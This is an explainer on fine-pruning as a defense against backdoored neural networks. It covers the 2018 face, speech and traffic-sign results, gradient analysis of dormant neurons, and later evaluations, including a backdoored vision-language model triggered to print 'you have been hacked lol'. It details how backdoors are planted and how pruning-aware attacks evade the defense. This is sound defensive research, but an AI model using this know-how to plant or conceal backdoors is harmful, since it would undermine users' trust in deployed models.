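Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested fine-pruning on adapters that made the model output "you have been hacked lol" when an image contained the trigger. They ranked each adapter's neurons by mean activation on clean data, as in the original method. They then tried pruning ratios between 10% and 95% and kept the largest that reduced the model's clean score by no more than 2.5%, instead of stopping at the first excessive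 drop. Finally, they fine-tuned the adapter on 1,000 clean samples.

For image captions, the clean score was CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. A model that starts at 121.5 would have to stay above about 118.4. Choosing the largest acceptable ratio serves the same purpose as the one-at-a-time rule, with far fewer tests. In one captioning experiment, fine-pruning took 1,766 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,521 for fine-tuning alone, so ranking and pruning added about four minutes.

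The table gives attack success rates on captioning for two models. Before any defense, they ranged from 82% to 100%.

| Attack and trigger | LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning only | LLaVA-1.5, fine-pruning | Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning only | Qwen3-VL, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: patch of noise | 98.4% | 0.6% | 59.0% | 96.9% |
| Blended: faint picture over the whole image | 93.2% | 86.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |
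| WaNet: slight warping | 96.3% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| ISSBA: invisible pattern that varies by image | 83.6% | 17.0% | 36.9% | 16.0% |
| TrojVLM: patch | 96.1% | 3.7% | 96.1% | 70.3% |
| VLOOD: patch | 28.3% | 0.8% | 91.0% | 22.7% |

On LLaVA-1.5, fine-pruning beat fine-tuning alone against all six attacks, but on Qwen3-VL it left the BadNet and Blended backdoors stronger than fine-tuning alone did. After fine-pruning, the ISSBA attack on LLaVA-1.5 still succeeded 89.5% of the time when the model answered questions about images, compared with 17.0% when it captioned them.

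Yang and colleagues compared fine-pruning with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully, although they gave it 1,000 clean samples and their own method only 64. They attribute the uneven results to the backdoor lying in a few directions of the adapter's weight changes. A direction can involve many neurons, so removing the least active ones may leave most of it in place.

The 2.5% limit applied only to the pruning step, so the finished model could lose more than that. On Qwen3-VL with the Blended attack, the caption score fell from 67.9 to 55.7 after fine-pruning, a loss of 18%. Fine-tuning probably caused most of that drop, since fine-tuning alone lowered the score to 49.9.

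## Fine-tuning the pruned network

When the defender stops pruning, her network has lost a few points of clean accuracy and may still contain some or all of the backdoor. In the second step she fine-tunes it by training it further on clean data alone, starting from the attacker's weights, without the pruned channels, instead of from random ones. Liu and colleagues took the technique from transfer learning, where engineers adapt a network trained for one task to a related one. They use a smaller learning rate than when training from scratch because they expect the final weights to be close to the initial ones.

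Each training step has three parts:

1. Run a batch of clean inputs through the network and compute the loss *L*, which measures how far the outputs are from the true labels.
2. For every remaining weight *w*, compute the gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases.
3. Replace *w* with *w* − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate.

Liu and colleagues repeated this until the network converged. Later researchers often train for a fixed number of epochs (passes over the clean data) instead. For example, *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) reimplements fine-pruning with 100 epochs and a learning rate of 0.01.

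The pruned channels have to stay at zero during fine-tuning. In a plain ReLU network, a channel whose weights and bias are all zero receives no gradient, so it stays at zero. If no ReLU directly follows the layer, the zeroed weights can become nonzero again, so the defender should reset them after every step or delete the channels.

Fine-tuning is meant to restore the accuracy lost in pruning by adjusting the remaining weights to work without the missing channels. It is also meant to overwrite backdoor behavior in neurons that clean inputs also activate, because pruning leaves those neurons in place.

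The training objective directly rewards only the first job. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write the ideal objective as clean loss minus backdoor loss, where backdoor loss is low when triggered inputs get the attacker's label. The defender can compute only the clean loss. In the earlier three-channel example, the shared channel outputs at most 6 on clean signs and 10 on a stop sign with the trigger. Clean signs activate this channel, so fine-tuning can change its weights, but no clean example penalizes the output of 10, so any removal of the backdoor would be a side effect.

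### Why fine-tuning can miss a dormant neuron

Take one ReLU unit with inputs hⱼ, incoming weights wⱼ and bias b. It computes z = Σ wⱼhⱼ + b and outputs a = max(0, z). An outgoing weight v carries that output to the score s of some class, adding v × a. If g = ∂L/∂s, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂v = g · a

∂L/∂wⱼ = g · v · φ′(z) · hⱼ

∂L/∂b = g · v · φ′(z)

where φ′(z), the slope of the ReLU, is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If z is negative on every clean input, both a and φ′(z) are always zero, and so are all three gradients. Fine-tuning then leaves the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight exactly as the attacker set them. For a whole channel, z must be negative at every position of every clean input.

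Suppose the unit has w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1, b = −3 and v = 1.5, and feeds the "speed limit" score. With the usual cross-entropy loss, g for a stop sign equals the probability that the network assigns to "speed limit". The last column shows what would happen if the defender had a triggered stop sign with its correct label.

| | Ordinary clean stop sign | Unusual clean stop sign | Stop sign with the trigger |
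|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs h₁, h₂ | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Weighted sum z | −3 | 1 | 7 |
| Output a | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| g | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient of w₁ | 0 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Gradient of w₂ | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Gradient of b | 0 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Gradient of v | 0 | 0.1 | 7 |

The trigger makes the unit add 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 to the "speed limit" score. One step on the triggered sign, at a learning rate of 0.01, would cut that to about 9.1. Any number of steps on the ordinary clean sign would leave it at 10.5 if the unit's inputs stayed the same. *BAN* (2024), a later backdoor defense, also says that standard fine-tuning fails because clean data does not activate the backdoor.

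Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient. This affects dormant neurons too, but only a little. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995, so 1,000 steps shrink it by about 0.5%. If decay also applies to the bias, the unit's contribution on the triggered sign falls from 10.5 to about 10.4. The unit stays dormant because decay shrinks its incoming weights and bias by the same factor, so a negative sum remains negative.

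A thousand steps is realistic. In the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 256 and 100 epochs on 5% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 50,000 training examples, that comes to about 1,000 steps. They also use momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each update into the next and makes decay about ten times as strong. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, each weight would then shrink by about 5% and the contribution would fall to about 9.5, which is probably still enough to decide the label.

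### Limits of the derivation

The zero-gradient result requires a neuron to be silent on every clean input in the fine-tuning set, which a low average activation does not guarantee. The gradient of an incoming weight depends on whether the neuron is active, not directly on how large its output is. A neuron that outputs 0.02 on every clean input has the same mean activation as one that outputs 10 on 1 input in 500, so the pruning step ranks them equally. During fine-tuning, however, the first neuron's incoming weights receive an average gradient 500 times as large, other factors being equal.

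Changes elsewhere in the network can also affect a dormant neuron. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) notes that a ReLU with zero gradient can recover only if its input distribution changes. Fine-tuning earlier layers can cause such a change. In the example above, if h₁ rose from 1 to 3 on the ordinary stop sign, z would become 1 and the unit would start to receive gradients. The backdoor can also fail while the unit's own weights stay fixed. If h₁ fell from 6 to 2 on the triggered sign, z would be −1 and the trigger would no longer activate the unit.

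Batch normalization can also shift the ReLU's inputs during fine-tuning. Training software usually updates each channel's stored mean and standard deviation from the current batch, without using gradients. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore moves these values away from those that the attacker's poisoned data produced.

The derivation does not fit some architectures. In PreAct-ResNet18, a common test network, the last convolutional layer's output joins a shortcut before it reaches a ReLU, so negative values still pass through and the layer's weights can receive gradients. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) had to add a ReLU to plot this layer's activations in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*.

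Direct measurements on the same architecture suggest a different reason why fine-tuning is weak. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blended backdoor. They ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their activation, then measured each neuron's gradient on a batch of clean images. The gradients were small everywhere and did not differ noticeably between the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor and the rest. If dormancy were the main obstacle, the neurons tied to the backdoor should have had much smaller gradients.

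Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the network already fitting clean data well. In the notation above, g is close to zero on nearly every clean input, so even active neurons barely change. Zhu and colleagues tested one attack and one batch, which is too little to reject the dormancy explanation for the 2018 networks. But the result shows that a neuron can be active on clean inputs and still barely change during fine-tuning.

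### Why pruning comes first

Liu and colleagues describe pruning and fine-tuning as complementary. Fine-tuning on clean inputs cannot change the neurons that those inputs leave inactive, but pruning removes those neurons first. For a backdoor to survive pruning, the attacker has to put it in neurons that clean inputs activate, where fine-tuning can change the weights.

| Where the backdoor is | Effect of pruning | Effect of fine-tuning |
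|---|---|---|
| Neurons dormant on clean inputs | Removes them | Leaves them unchanged if they remain |
| Neurons that clean inputs also activate | Removes other, idle neurons | Can change their weights, with no guarantee of removing the backdoor |

Reversing the order would lose part of this benefit, because fine-tuning could not repair the accuracy loss that pruning later caused. Pruning first may also help with the second job, because it raises the loss on clean data and so produces larger gradients in the remaining neurons during fine-tuning. This would partly offset the problem that Zhu and colleagues measured, although Liu and colleagues do not make this argument.

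Lin and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning, used to recover accuracy after pruning, can bring the backdoor back. Their own defense penalizes large gradients to prevent this. Anyone testing the method with a known trigger should therefore measure the attack success rate both after pruning and after fine-tuning.

### Computing cost

Unlike pruning, fine-tuning requires a backward pass to compute gradients, but Liu and colleagues found it fast compared with training from scratch. Their fine-tuning runs on AlexNet, the speech network, finished within an hour, whereas they cite more than six days for training AlexNet from scratch. The six-day figure comes from another paper, so the comparison is approximate. They also report that their networks converged in a few minutes on high-end GPUs, and argue that even on a GPU ten times slower, fine-pruning would still take far less time than full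 training.

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that conventional fine-tuning of a CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs takes about 0.62 GPU hours, or 37 minutes.

Pruning can take longer than fine-tuning if it is implemented carelessly. In Wu and colleagues' formulas for computation, pruning requires one forward pass over the clean data for each channel tested, and fine-tuning requires one forward and one backward pass per epoch. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so 100 epochs of fine-tuning take about as long as 300 forward passes. Testing all 512 channels of a layer would require 512 forward passes. Storing the layer's outputs, as described earlier, avoids most of this work.

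### Starting weights chosen by the attacker

Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if the attacker can find weights close to a local minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor still works, fine-tuning will settle into that minimum and the backdoor will survive. They had no strong guarantee that such weights do not exist.

Later evidence suggests that ordinary attacks often produce them without any special effort. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks carrying four different backdoors, using all the clean training data so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. They then measured both losses along the straight line from the initial weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights θ₁, and the same distance beyond:

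θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀), with t from 0 to 2

Between t = 0 and t = 1, clean loss fell, but backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Slightly beyond t = 1, backdoor loss rose sharply and attack success dropped, with little increase in clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too soon. This shows why a small learning rate, which keeps the weights near their starting point, can weaken the defense. These networks had not been pruned, so the experiment tests only the second step of fine-pruning.

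A deliberate attacker can in principle prevent fine-tuning from changing the network at all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that anyone can rebuild a neural network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that it computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss, which means gradient descent never changes it. The construction works like an error-correcting code, in which no single weight affects the output by itself. The 2018 threat model fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a layer, but someone who downloads a finished model, architecture included, does not have that protection. The theorem does not cover pruning, which removes many weights at once.

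### Adding noise before fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues suggest strengthening fine-pruning by adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, to push the network away from the minimum the attacker chose. They reason that some amount of noise must work, since enough of it would be equivalent to starting again from random weights. They did not test the idea, and left open how much noise a defender would need.

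In the limiting case, the network is trained from scratch. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this for CIFAR-10 in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, using small sets of clean images. Their networks reached 50% clean accuracy with 2,500 images and 20% with 50, compared with 84% and 46% for fine-tuning a backdoored network on the same images. A user who outsourced training but kept her full dataset could recover from heavy noise with more computation, but a defender with few clean images could not.

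Zhao and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Clean accuracy fell to 21% and 24%, while the attacks still succeeded 97% and 91% of the time. The noise ruined accuracy on clean images before it removed the backdoor, although a damaged network that assigns most images to the attacker's class would also show a high attack success rate. Because the networks were not fine-tuned afterward, the experiment only partly tests the 2018 proposal.

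*PBP* (2024), a defense for malware classifiers, combines noise with fine-tuning. In tests using Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.05 to 2, more noise lowered both attack success and clean accuracy. *PBP* recommends values between 0.5 and 1.0. The method also reverses the gradient updates for neurons it identifies as suspicious, so these results do not show how well the noise would work alone.

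*BAN* replaces random noise with a search for the changes to each neuron's weights and biases that most increase the loss on clean inputs. It then trains the network to give the right answers both with and without those changes. This is meant to make backdoor neurons affect the output during training, so that they receive gradients even though the defender has no triggered inputs.

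## The 2018 results on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested pruning, fine-tuning and fine-pruning on three backdoored networks. They trained the networks themselves, following attacks from earlier papers.

| | Faces | Spoken digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | DeepID | AlexNet | Faster R-CNN |
| Data | 1,283 people, 100 images each | 3,000 training and 1,684 test recordings | 6,889 training and 1,724 test images |
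| Trigger | A particular pair of sunglasses | A fixed pattern of noise | A sticky note on the sign |
| Attacker's goal | Identify the wearer as one chosen person | Answer with the next digit up | Any wrong class |
| Clean accuracy | 97.8% | 99% | 85% |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 77% | 99.2% |

### How they built the backdoors

The sunglasses attack comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which used frames from YouTube videos of 1,595 people, reduced to 1,283 after excluding those with fewer than 100 images. In the 2017 experiments, a DeepID network trained without the backdoor classified 97.83% of clean test images correctly, so the backdoored network's 97.8% would not have made a user suspicious.

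Liu and colleagues used 90% of the images for training. They chose 180 people at random, superimposed the sunglasses on their faces and changed their labels to the target person's. They don't say how many images of each person they altered, so the poisoning ratio could be from about 0.2% to 14%. Even the lowest ratio would probably have been enough for the backdoor to work, because 57 poisoned images produced an attack success rate of around 90% in the 2017 experiments, under a stricter rule that counted a success only if the network's confidence exceeded 85%.

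The speech network, AlexNet, has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It takes each recording as a spectrogram, an image showing how the sound's frequencies change over time. The trigger is meant to make the network classify a spoken "three" as "four" and a spoken "nine" as "zero". Liu and colleagues added 300 triggered recordings to the 3,000 clean ones, so the poisoning ratio is 10% relative to the clean recordings or 9.1% of the combined set.

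Liu and colleagues modelled their speech experiment on an earlier attack but inserted the backdoor differently. The original attackers had no access to the training data. They modified a trained network, using a trigger they had generated to excite chosen neurons. Liu and colleagues poisoned the training data instead, so their results do not show how fine-pruning would perform against the original method.

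The traffic-sign experiment reproduced the untargeted attack of Gu and colleagues. For every training image, the attack added a copy with a sticky note on the sign and a random incorrect label. The poisoned copies therefore equaled 50% of the enlarged training set, or 100% of the original one. The resulting network correctly classified fewer than 1% of signs with the sticky note.

Liu and colleagues describe a training set and a test set for each task, but they don't say which images they used to rank the channels and decide when to stop pruning. If they used the test set for this as well as for scoring, the clean accuracy they report after pruning could be slightly too high. They also don't say how much clean data they used for fine-tuning. This omission matters more in practice, because a defender with a few hundred clean examples can't tell whether that is close to the amount Liu and colleagues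 used.

### Pruning alone

With the 4% limit on lost accuracy, pruning alone gave these results:

| Network | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% |

Attack success fell sharply after the removal of 68% to 82% of the channels, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. The idle-neuron argument predicts both results. They are the 2018 paper's best support for that argument because they come from removing the neurons instead of only observing them.

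Liu and colleagues describe all three pruned networks as immune to the attacks. That fits the face network but not the traffic-sign network, where the attack still succeeded 35% of the time after pruning. If the sign backdoor had depended entirely on dormant channels, pruning should have cut that rate to roughly 9%, the rate for an honestly trained network. Either some of the backdoor was in channels that clean signs also use, or pruning made the network worse at reading signs with notes on them.

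The three rates are also hard to compare with one another. Suppose a defense breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label but leaves the network guessing at random whenever the trigger appears:

- **Faces:** the network would pick the target person once in 1,283 guesses, for an attack success rate of 0.08%.
- **Speech:** it would pick the next digit up once in ten guesses, for a rate of 10%.
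- **Traffic signs:** it would be right a third of the time. With clean accuracy of 85%, the untargeted formula gives 1 − (0.333 / 0.85), or 61%.

By this standard, the 13% for speech is close to chance. The 0% for faces shows that the sunglasses no longer made the network mistake people for the target, but it does not show that the network could recognize them. Liu and colleagues do not report robust accuracy, which would show whether it could.

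Liu and colleagues could see from their plots of attack success that a 4% limit suited these three networks, but it may not suit other networks.

### Adding fine-tuning

The next table compares fine-tuning alone with fine-pruning for the same three attacks.

| Network | Measure | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Clean accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Faces | Attack success rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
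| Speech | Clean accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Speech | Attack success rate | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | Clean accuracy | 84.9% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| Traffic signs | Attack success rate | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The benefit of combining pruning and fine-tuning is clearest for speech. The attack still worked on 43.5% of triggered recordings after fine-tuning alone and 13% after pruning alone, but only 2% after both. Combining them lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points, or about three more mistakes on 1,684 test recordings.

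On traffic signs, fine-tuning alone barely weakened the backdoor, while pruning alone cut attack success to 35%. Fine-tuning after pruning lowered it only slightly further, to 28.8%, but also more than recovered the lost accuracy on clean inputs.

Liu and colleagues argue that 29% is less alarming than it looks, because any mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success for an untargeted attack. This is a fair point, but the honestly trained network of Gu and colleagues faced the same rule and scored about 9%. Rearranging the formula gives the share of triggered signs that each network classified correctly:

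accuracy on triggered inputs = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defense | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| Backdoored, fine-tuned | 85.7% | 6.8% |
| Backdoored, fine-pruned | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| Honestly trained, from Gu and colleagues | 90.0% | 82.0% |

Fine-pruning therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy on triggered signs but left the network about 20 points short of one trained on clean data. The comparison is approximate because the two teams trained their networks separately. Even so, signs with sticky notes on them would still be a serious problem for a driver relying on the fine-pruned network.

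In the face experiment, fine-tuning alone and fine-pruning both eliminated the attack without reducing accuracy. Pruning alone also reduced attack success to 0%. Since either step alone stopped the attack, this experiment cannot show that a defender needs both.

The face result is also hard to reconcile with the zero-gradient argument, under which fine-tuning should not change neurons that clean inputs never activate. Liu and colleagues had plotted such neurons in the face network, yet fine-tuning reduced attack success from 100% to 0%. The argument fits the sign network well, since fine-tuning achieved little there, but it fits the speech network only partly.

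Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Changes in earlier layers may have stopped the sunglasses from activating the backdoor neurons, or some clean faces may have activated those neurons, especially if some video frames showed people in dark glasses. Measuring the neurons' weights and activations before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report these measurements.

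### Results against the pruning-aware attack

Liu and colleagues also trained networks with a pruning-aware attack, which makes clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. In the face network, these inputs activated about 16% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. The share was about 15% in the speech network (roughly 38 of 256 channels) and 3% in the sign network (roughly 8 of 256).

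Pruning alone failed against all three:

- **Faces:** attack success did not fall until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%.
- **Speech:** reducing attack success to 13% cost 55 points of clean accuracy, compared with 4 for the ordinary attack.
- **Traffic signs:** attack success stayed high while clean accuracy fell.

Fine-tuning and fine-pruning did better.

| Network | Measure | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
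|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Clean accuracy | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Faces | Attack success rate | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Speech | Attack success rate | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Clean accuracy | 82.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Traffic signs | Attack success rate | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning should work better here than against the ordinary attack, because clean inputs activate the backdoor neurons. It did on the sign network, where fine-tuning alone left attack success at 41.9%, compared with 92.1% for the ordinary attack. On speech it did slightly worse, leaving attack success at 52%, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary attack.

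Against the pruning-aware attack, fine-tuning and fine-pruning worked equally well for faces and roughly equally well for traffic signs. For speech, fine-tuning left the attack working on more than half of triggered recordings, while fine-pruning stopped it completely. The speech results contradict Liu and colleagues' statement that the two defenses work equally well against this attack.

This gap is surprising if, as the paper says, pruning removes only decoys, the idle channels that the attacker left for the defender to find. Removing idle channels should make almost no difference to fine-tuning.

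A likely explanation is that pruning removed some active channels as well as the decoys. In the speech network, attack success declined gradually as Liu and colleagues pruned active channels, so pruning may have damaged the backdoor enough for fine-tuning to disable it. This is a guess, because they don't report how many channels they removed before fine-tuning.

### Clean accuracy minus attack success

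To compare strategies, Liu and colleagues define the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success rate, and they treat the contest as zero-sum. For a fine-tuned speech network with the ordinary backdoor, the utility is 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555. They tabulate utilities only for speech, but the same subtraction gives the values for the face and traffic-sign networks.

| Network | Defense | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
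|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Speech | Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Faces | Fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Faces | Fine-pruning | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the defender should always choose fine-pruning. For speech and traffic signs, it does better than fine-tuning against both the ordinary attack and the pruning-aware one. For faces, the two defenses tie against the ordinary attack, and fine-tuning is ahead by a negligible 0.001 against the pruning-aware attack.

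They also argue that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. The results for traffic signs strongly support this, since the defender's utility after fine-tuning is −0.064 under the ordinary attack and 0.453 under the pruning-aware attack. The results for speech support the opposite choice, where the defender's utility is lower under the pruning-aware attack (0.468) than under the ordinary one (0.555).

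An attacker who expects fine-pruning would prefer the ordinary attack on the speech network and the pruning-aware attack on the traffic-sign network. He would gain little in either case by choosing the better attack, which is an advantage of fine-pruning. With fine-tuning alone, a defender who guessed the attack wrong could lose about half a point of utility on traffic signs.

The table doesn't include pruning alone. Assuming pruning lowers clean accuracy by the full 4 points, its utility against the ordinary attack is about 0.95 − 0.13 = 0.82 for speech and 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 for signs. Both are well above the values for fine-tuning alone. A defender who could run a network but not train it would therefore have done better on these two tasks by pruning than one who only fine-tuned, provided the attacker had not anticipated pruning.

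Utility also gives clean accuracy and attack success equal weight. A speech network with 70% clean accuracy and no working backdoor would score 0.70, ahead of the fine-tuned network with 99% accuracy and a 43.5% attack success rate. A user might prefer the fine-tuned network for dictation but accept neither for checking spoken security codes.

### Figures that differ within the paper

Several numbers vary slightly between the paper's text and its tables, which can cause confusion when later work quotes them:

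- The ordinary face attack starts at 99% success in the account of pruning, but at 100% elsewhere.
- The ordinary sign attack starts at 98%, 99.1% or 99.2%, depending on the passage.
- The abstract mentions attack success of 0% with a 0.4% drop in clean accuracy, whereas the results section puts the worst drop at 0.2%.
- The text describes clean accuracy as the same for the ordinary and pruning-aware attacks before any defense, but the sign networks scored 84.9% and 82.0%.

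The differences in starting attack success are too small to affect any conclusion. The two accuracy losses may be measured against different baselines. After fine-pruning, the pruning-aware speech network had 98.6% clean accuracy and 0% attack success. Its clean accuracy was 0.2 points lower than before the defense, and 0.4 points lower than the ordinary backdoored network's starting accuracy of 99.0%.

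Fine-pruning achieved the abstract's combination of 0% attack success and a small accuracy loss only in the best cases. After fine-pruning, the ordinary speech attack still succeeded 2% of the time, and neither traffic-sign attack fell below 28%. The 2018 figures are therefore best cited with their task and attack.

### One training recipe for each attack

All three networks use the same type of architecture, each task has only one trigger, and the tables give a single figure for each combination of attack and defense. Differences as large as 92.1% and 28.8% are unlikely to be noise, but it is hard to know without repeated training runs whether the 5-point gap between fine-tuning and fine-pruning on the pruning-aware sign network would reappear.

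Whether fine-pruning works can depend on how the backdoored network was trained. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) notes that the 2018 observations about neuron activity came from BadNets trained with a single set of hyperparameters. It varied the learning rate, batch size, starting weights, data preprocessing and optimizer, and found BadNets that did not fit the idle-neuron pattern. In 2018, fine-pruning had reduced the sunglasses attack's success rate to 0%, but the same attack survived when the network was trained with different settings, because clean faces now activated the backdoor neurons too.

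## When the backdoor sits in neurons that clean inputs also use

The sunglasses backdoor that survived shows the main weakness of fine-pruning. The defender ranks channels only by their response to clean inputs, so a channel that both the ordinary task and the backdoor use appears worth keeping. As she prunes toward that channel, clean accuracy falls before attack success does, so the stopping rule ends the pruning while the backdoor still works.

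### Moving the trigger to a busy channel

In the earlier eight-channel example, the backdoor used channels G and D, which clean inputs barely activated. Suppose it instead uses channel C, which has the layer's second-highest mean activation. On clean signs, C might respond to red borders and average 1.60, while the trigger drives it to 15. Only the 1.60 counts toward C's rank. The numbers are again invented, and only the last column is new.

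| Channels removed | Latest channel removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success, backdoor in G and D | Attack success, backdoor in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 95.0% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | B | 95.0% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | G | 94.9% | 58% | 99% |
| 4 | D | 94.8% | 3% | 99% |
| 5 | A | 93.6% | 3% | 99% |
| 6 | H | 91.7% | 3% | 99% |
| 7 | C | 72.0% | 5% | 8% |

Clean accuracy is the same in both cases, so the defender again stops before removing C. If the backdoor is in C, she has removed six channels and lost 3.3 points of accuracy without weakening the attack. Removing C would have required a limit of 23 points on lost accuracy, and a loss that large would ruin the classifier.

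Her only remaining protection is fine-tuning, which can change C's weights but may leave its response to the trigger in place. If fine-tuning brings clean accuracy back to 95% in both cases, she still cannot tell the safe network from the backdoored one by testing on clean data.

A backdoor can also use both idle and busy channels. If this backdoor used both D and C, removing D might cut attack success to 60%, and it would stay there until she stopped pruning.

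### Nine BadNets from the same laboratory

In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Akshaj Veldanda and Siddharth Garg tested fine-pruning on nine BadNets. Garg was one of the three researchers who introduced the defense. The networks classified digits, everyday objects, German traffic signs and faces. The triggers ranged from a Post-it note to a photo filter that changes the whole image. One backdoor needed two shapes to appear together, and two others responded to any of three changes to a face.

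| Trigger and attacker's goal | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern; each class becomes the next one | 97.76% | 97.60% | 95.91% | 57.35% |
| Fixed noise, poisoned examples correctly labeled; one target | 89.02% | 99.13% | 100% | 14.68% |
| Yellow triangle and red square together; one target | 87.71% | 88.26% | 99.90% | 99.62% |
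| Post-it note; one target | 95.46% | 94.58% | 99.82% | 99.69% |
| Photo filter; one target | 95.08% | 95.37% | 90.06% | 45.50% |
| Sunglasses; one target | 97.89% | 97.18% | 99.98% | 95.97% |
| Lipstick; one target | 97.19% | 97.86% | 91.51% | 90.53% |
| Lipstick, colored eyebrows or sunglasses; one shared target | 95.84% | 97.31% | 92.22%, 92.24%, 100% | 45.04%, 64.71%, 94.94% |
| Lipstick, colored eyebrows or sunglasses; a different target for each | 95.93% | 96.91% | 91.51%, 91.39%, 100% | 52.36%, 82.34%, 0% |

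Veldanda and Garg counted a defense as successful if it brought attack success below 20%, a threshold they considered generous. Fine-pruning met it on only one of the nine networks. When each trigger is counted separately, fine-pruning succeeded on 2 of 13.

The sunglasses results are the most striking, because in 2018 fine-pruning eliminated an attack with the same kind of trigger on the same collection of faces. Here, the attack still succeeded 95.97% of the time in the single-trigger network after fine-pruning. In the two networks with three triggers, the sunglasses attack succeeded 94.94% of the time in one and 0% in the other. How fine-pruning does against one network is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against another with the same trigger.

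The one network on which fine-pruning succeeded classified only 89.02% of clean inputs correctly before the defense, but 99.13% afterward. Fine-tuning had many ordinary mistakes to correct, and correcting them may have changed the weights enough to disable the backdoor. Fine-tuning had less to improve in the other eight networks, where clean accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points.

On the eight networks where fine-pruning missed the 20% target, it would still have seemed to work by every measure available to a defender. Clean accuracy rose on five of them and fell by at most 0.88 points on the other three.

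Veldanda and Garg searched for training settings that made the attacks as effective as possible, so one success in nine is not an estimate of how often fine-pruning works against typical backdoors. They also plotted neuron activations only for the sunglasses network, so overlap is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the other failures.

### Fewer assumptions about the trigger

According to the same evaluation, fine-pruning relies on fewer assumptions about the attack than other defenses do. It does not require the trigger to have a particular size or shape, or every triggered input to go to the same class.

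Both assumptions were common. Wang, Yao and colleagues' *Neural Cleanse* searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign every input to one class, then trains the network to ignore that patch. This works better against a small sticker than against sunglasses or a photo filter. STRIP, a defense that screens inputs instead of repairing the network, blends each input with other images and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. It works best when the trigger forces the same prediction whatever else the image contains.

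The first attack in the table shifts each class to the next, so it has no single target. Neural Cleanse failed on it, and STRIP let through 99.22% of triggered inputs. Fine-pruning did better, reducing attack success from 95.91% to 57.35%, but not enough to make the network safe.

On other attacks, the defenses with stronger assumptions did better. Neural Cleanse reduced the Post-it attack's success rate to 12.39%, while fine-pruning left it at 99.69%. Neural Cleanse also beat fine-pruning on the single-trigger sunglasses network, with an attack success rate of 38.09%, although Veldanda and Garg had to supply the attacker's target class. No defense they tested worked on all nine networks.

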